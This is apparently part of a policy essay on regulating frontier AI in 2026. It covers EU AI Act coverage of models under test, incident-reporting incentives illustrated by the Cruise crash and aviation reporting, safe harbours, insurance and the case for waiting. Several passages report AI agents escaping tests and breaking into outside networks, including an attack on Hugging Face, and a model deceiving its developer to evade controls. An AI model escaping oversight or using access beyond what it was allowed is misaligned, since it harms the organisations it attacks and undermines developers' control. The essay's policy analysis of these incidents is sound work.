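Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

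### Does the EU's law cover a model still under test?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so it didn't have to rely on an older statute. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

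That October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and a dispute over whether the act covers models that escape from a test.

The dispute arises because the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market. This exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. A model's unintended break-in to a company's network doesn't fit that definition well, even though the network is real.

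The AI Office has a better argument if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, because the exclusion would be much harder to use. It can also point to passages in the act that describe risk management as continuing throughout the model's life. Even so, the developer might not have had to report the break-ins. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and entering a company's network may cause none of these.

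Even a law passed early can leave a gap that regulators try to close after an incident. If the office decides that the act always covered tests like these, it will also be claiming authority late, though over a much narrower question than in the American cases.

### How 2026 compares with the older cases

| 2026 | What the government did | Legal power it cited | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
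| 2 June | Ordered a voluntary testing framework | No statute | A model with exceptional hacking skills |
| 12 June | Required licences for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control law | A jailbreak with no reported victim |
| 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None reported | A preview of the model's abilities |
| 29 September | Signed the Accord with AI companies | None, as it is voluntary | Break-ins during tests |
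| 9 October | Demanded incident reports | None | Visa applications and a false police tip |
| October | Opened an EU inquiry | The AI Act | Break-ins by AI agents |

Of the American moves, only the export order is a late claim in the strict sense. It came three days after Fable's launch, a short delay compared with the decades for which the FDA tolerated laboratories' own tests. But it was late for the kind of use it covered, because people around the world had been using American chatbots since 2022, and other American software over the internet for much longer, without the Commerce Department treating this as an export.

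The order also applied only to future conduct. Anthropic's loss came from having to stop selling. Lutnick didn't fine the company for the three days in which foreigners had used Fable, so it had no reason to argue that it lacked fair notice.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic had cooperated with the government, whereas Uber's self-driving cars and Coinbase's exchange ran into trouble after the companies had refused a regulator's process. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, helped with the June order for about ten weeks, and had American and British officials test Fable's safeguards before launch. None of this protected it when officials changed their minds. It had no formal approval to rely on because no agency had the power to give one.

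Anthropic's earlier contacts may still have shortened the ban, because the company already knew the officials and testers it had to convince. A developer they didn't know might have taken months. Nobody can check this, since the government has never applied such an order to another developer.

Developers mostly reacted by cooperating more closely with the government. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could give officials a reason to ignore minor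 flaws. The law firm A&O Shearman had already advised companies to approach agencies early if they wanted to become trusted partners.

Trust in the process was not why developers cooperated. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that government bodies might single it out for investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas. A developer that cooperates in these conditions may be trying to stay on good terms with particular officials as much as to make its models safer. Such cooperation could lose its value when those officials leave, just as the crypto firms' legal position changed when Gensler left the SEC.

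## What would make early contact and honest reporting pay?

A firm has reason to report honestly when it expects to lose less by coming forward than by keeping quiet. Many AI firms don't have that reason now, because a report can prompt a regulator to claim jurisdiction after the fact over the firm and its whole industry. For example, laboratories that voluntarily showed the FDA their data helped the agency argue for regulating every laboratory.

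Suppose one of the five firms whose AI agents run office buildings discovers that its agent kept a fire door locked during a drill. Nobody was hurt, and only the firm knows. If the firm reports the fault, the fire-safety authority steps in and the firm loses $300 million. If it quietly repairs the agent, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will reveal the fault, in which case the firm loses the same $300 million plus a penalty for hiding it.

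Before any penalty, silence costs the firm $60 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make reporting the better choice. If the chance of exposure were 60 percent, a penalty of just over $200 million would be enough. Leniency could also work, but only if it brought the cost of reporting below $60 million.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash even though they were almost certain to learn the rest. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software mistook this for a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

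Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met state and federal officials that day, they played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging, apparently expecting officials to see it for themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the first part of the video, and a poor internet connection may have been the cause. The department learned about the rest of the video from another agency. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

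On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. A month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

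Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It reported that executives had been preoccupied with showing the press that a human driver had caused the first collision. It did not find that they had set out to deceive officials, but Cruise was paying the firm, which may have made it more lenient.

An honest account might not have saved Cruise's permits, since the department also objected to how the car had behaved. But it would have spared the company the federal penalties and probably some of the distrust. The fines came to about $2 million, which was little for a business of this size, and the suspension mattered far more. A regulator that can halt a firm's business can deter lying without large fines, but the same power makes firms afraid to tell the truth.

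Cruise also had little chance of keeping the secret, because the crash happened on a public street, the victim survived, the car recorded it, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order was already in force. But when an AI model misbehaves during a private test, its developer may be the only one who knows.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

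The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report hazards and their own errors in return for limited immunity. Many pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, as long as:

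- the violation was unintentional
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't call the pilot's competence into question
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.

The FAA can still investigate the violation if it learns of it from another source, and can put it on the pilot's record. The immunity doesn't stop anyone from suing, and a pilot whose mistake caused an accident like Cruise's wouldn't qualify for it.

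The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, under which it will usually forgo a fine if an airline reports an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that 46 of its planes had missed inspections for cracks. It then kept flying them for more than a week, but a local FAA supervisor still accepted the disclosure. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine only after FAA inspectors had taken their complaints to Congress, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A programme that offers leniency for reporting therefore needs someone other than the firm's regular supervisor to check that the firm has fixed the problem.

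AI developers could send their reports to a body with no enforcement powers, as pilots do. Firms' distrust of investigators is already a problem in cybersecurity. In *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026), the FBI's Brett Leatherman complains that companies misunderstand how the bureau uses the data they share. He says it uses the data to help victims and investigate attacks.

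Immunity from penalties would help an AI developer less than it helps a pilot. The FAA already has clear authority over pilots, so a pilot's report doesn't expand it. A developer's report, however, might give an agency the incident it needs to claim jurisdiction after the fact. The developer would then fear having to switch off its model more than a fine, especially since the fair-notice rule already protects it from most fines for past conduct.

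### Incidents that developers can keep to themselves

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI and other firms later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

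California had a law on reporting such incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. The law requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. It recognises four kinds:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
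- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have hurt anyone, so the first and third kinds don't apply, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. The fourth kind comes closest to describing an agent that escapes from a test, but a developer can argue that its agent exploited a weakness in the test without deceiving anyone.

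The law removes one reason not to report by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. But California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation for failing to report. A fine that small would have almost no effect on the firm's decision in the fire-door example.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends mainly on the result, so a developer often doesn't have to report a break-in. A break-in that exposes personal data may be an exception, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for these models asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. This rule fits the summer's events better, but signing the code is voluntary and developers judge for themselves what is "serious".

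In both places, a firm can lawfully keep quiet about a near miss like the United crew's in 1974. A lower reporting threshold would bring officials many more reports, most of them trivial. NHTSA cut back its crash reporting in 2025 partly for this reason. For frontier AI the extra work seems small, because so few developers would be filing reports.

### The White House offers leniency

In October 2026 American officials said that reporting was "not optional". The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, took a gentler approach at its meeting on 12 November and advised agencies to be lenient with companies that report cybersecurity problems. Accounts differ on which companies it meant.

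Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the advice as help for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Agencies were to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the blog of Emergent, a software vendor, instead describes a 12-month promise to AI companies that report their own security incidents.

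The first account is more believable. Reuters' report on the meeting, carried by The Express Tribune, says officials discussed standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents and, separately, ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent also gives two different dates for the meeting. Still, a promise to companies that report "vulnerabilities and incidents" could be worded broadly enough for a developer to claim it.

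A White House memo of 7 December made the policy more formal. It instructed agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix whatever they report. Agencies were given 12 months to propose ways of easing liability, so a company that reported an incident the day after the memo had no firm promise of reduced liability.

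The task force called disclosure compulsory in October, so if agencies apply the memo to AI developers, they will have to decide whether a developer's report can count as voluntary. A developer that reports a break-in may want to call the report voluntary to get the memo's protection, and also call it compulsory to stay on good terms with the task force.

The memo also can't bind state attorneys general or people who sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposes going further. Its *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* argues against a Senate proposal to limit both large technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them, at a time when AI is adding to security threats. The objection is strong if a firm can earn protection just by reporting, because a company that ignored a known weakness could then escape the consequences by reporting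 the attack afterward. The aviation rules avoid much of this problem by excluding deliberate violations and accidents from protection.

### A register before there are rules

A regulator could ask developers to register long before it tells them how to build anything. Registration is a small burden on a firm and lets officials know whom to call. It also weakens one advantage of racing, which is that a firm unknown to the regulator can delay hearing the regulator's view.

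The United States briefly had something close to this. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model they were training with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule.

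Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure military supplies, and critics argued that it didn't give him the power he claimed. A register can thus itself begin with a late claim of jurisdiction. Firms may also suspect that registration is the first step towards control. A law that creates a register could ease some of these concerns by stating what the agency may not do with the list.

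A register wouldn't stop an accident either. Its value depends on whether officials use the time to learn about the products and tell firms what they expect.

### Rules with an expiry date

Cortez, who criticised the FDA for leaving a software policy in draft for decades, suggests another way for agencies to act before they know enough. They can issue a binding rule that expires on a set date unless they renew it, which limits how long a mistaken rule lasts. Firms then know what the regulator expects, so they are more likely to benefit from preparing for its demands.

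The FAA did this for air taxis, small aircraft that take off vertically and then fly like aeroplanes. In October 2024, before any company carried paying passengers in the United States in these aircraft, it issued rules for operating them and training their pilots. The rules last ten years, and the agency plans to use what it learns to write permanent ones.

Expiry dates don't solve the problem Wansley identified, since an agency must go through the same slow procedure to issue a temporary rule as a permanent one, and must repeat it to renew the rule. An industry that dislikes the rule can wait for it to expire or work to block the renewal.

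A useful law can also lapse because Congress is busy with something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about threats, expired in 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap kept the protections in place until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities wanted them extended to 2035. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, but in November Reuters described the law as still in force. When journalists who cover the law disagree about whether it applies, a company's lawyers may well advise against sharing anything.

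### Safe harbours and sandboxes

A safe harbour can reward precautions as well as reports. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security programme followed a recognised standard at the time. A similar law for AI would let careful firms avoid a larger share of a loss. It would also address the problem Kolstad and colleagues studied, where firms don't know how much care a court will expect.

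Firms may follow the standard and ignore everything else. A bank's computers change slowly enough for a written standard to stay useful for years, but a standard for frontier models might be out of date within months. Victims would then have no claim against a developer that met the outdated standard but still harmed them.

Sandboxes mainly reduce the cost and delay of early engagement. In the building-agents example, engaging first costs a firm $100 million in lost profit, mostly because it launches later. If a sandbox halved that loss, engaging would be worth $388 million instead of $338 million, compared with $308 million for racing. That $50 million gain is probably larger than any promise about past penalties would produce. The British sandbox may have helped firms raise money, but studies of it disagree.

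Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would offer AI developers two-year trial waivers from federal rules, renewable up to four times. A trial could therefore last ten years. By then the product might have millions of users, and ending the waiver would be as hard as banning a product that had never been through a trial.

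A sandbox also attracts only firms that some rule is holding back. Doctronic needed Utah's permission, but the maker of a general chatbot would gain little from a waiver because few rules stop it from launching. Sandboxes are therefore least useful in an unregulated niche, where firms are most tempted to race.

### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to set standards for developers and inspect them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

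This would change the choice between racing and engaging more than most of the other proposals, because the developer would know from the day it joined how officials would treat it after an accident. Private bodies could also pay more than the government does for scarce technical staff, and change their standards without years of rulemaking. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have set up a similar system, but it stalled in committee.

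But developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, so an inspector that was too strict would lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. The government could withdraw an inspector's authorisation for being too lax, but it would need its own experts to notice, and a shortage of such experts is a main reason to use private inspectors.

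The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises another doubt about a plan proposed by one frontier developer. With only about five such developers, a government team might inspect them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The institute also thinks that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. If so, it is dangerous to offer developers protection from lawsuits as part of a bargain. A narrower promise, covering only misuse that the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent, would keep more of the pressure on developers.

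### Making firms insure themselves

Compulsory insurance is aimed at firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause, such as the firm in the earlier example, which has $80 million in assets. Under strict liability, that firm refused to spend $5 million to halve its 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm.

Now suppose the law makes the firm buy insurance for the full $1 billion. An insurer that just covers its expected costs would charge $100 million, which the firm can't afford. Spending $5 million on the precaution would save the firm $50 million by halving the premium. If the product won't earn enough to cover even the lower premium, the firm has a good reason not to launch it.

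This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same price either way, and once insured, the firm has less reason to be careful than it had before.

American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since 1957. Each plant must carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in its rivals' safety, which the five firms in the earlier example lacked. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant. But the law also caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion, so the public bears the risk of any costs above that.

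Insurers have decades of experience with nuclear plants but very little with frontier models, and some have been trying to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims involving generative AI. If Congress made cover compulsory and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. If insurers sold it without understanding the risk, developers would pay for cover without becoming safer.

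Stricter liability would rely on courts instead. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But to set the amount, a jury would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts differ enormously on that. Large damages for near misses would also give firms another reason to hide them. In the fire-door example, they would make reporting more expensive, as well as being caught.

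### The case for waiting

All these remedies assume that regulators should get involved earlier, and there are serious reasons to doubt that. An agency that acts before it understands a technology may regulate the wrong thing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce disinformation. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Models far more capable than GPT-2 are now free to download. A licensing law written in the spring of 2019 would probably have been built around a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

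The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and barely covered models without one. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that firms needed weren't ready. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations had a similar weakness, since developers soon found ways to make models much more capable without more computing power in initial training.

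Early rules can also help the largest firms, which already employ lawyers and can spread the cost of complying over more customers. When the EU began enforcing its privacy law in 2018, many websites cut back on outside services that handle visitors' data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and that the market became 17 percent more concentrated within a week. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where Google and Facebook were strongest.

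Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California does by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects competition, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, and small companies are the least able to pay for an accident.

Supporters of restraint add that existing law covers most harms. Fraud, negligence and computer crime are unlawful whether or not AI is involved. In *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, Miller (2026) reports that state attorneys general are applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents, while the Trump administration uses export controls to pressure developers. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) describes a December hearing at which Democrats wanted new security rules in response to the summer's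 break-ins and Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it had.

The Republicans have a point, because a new statute does little if officials don't use it, and Congress may write a worse one in a hurry after a scandal. Waiting also lets courts collect facts about particular harms, as Kołacz and colleagues recommend when the type of harm is obvious. This argument seems to me mostly right for AI products, such as a faulty tax adviser, that cause familiar injuries one at a time.

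The case for waiting to regulate is much weaker for harms that no firm could pay for or that nobody outside the firm can see, because lawsuits can't do much about either. The objections to early rules also apply mainly to licences and technical requirements. If an agency sets up a register or collects reports of near misses and this turns out to be unnecessary, the result is some wasted paperwork. The best reason for waiting is that officials lack facts, and reports would give them those facts.

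Relying on existing law also exposes firms to late claims of jurisdiction. People who prefer existing law to new rules should therefore want agencies to explain early which statutes they think apply, to which products, and from when. In November 2026 Newsroom America noted reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer had promised a federal overview of the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers. Such an overview would give developers fair notice and a chance to dispute a claim before an accident makes it urgent, though it wouldn't settle whether the agencies are right about their powers.
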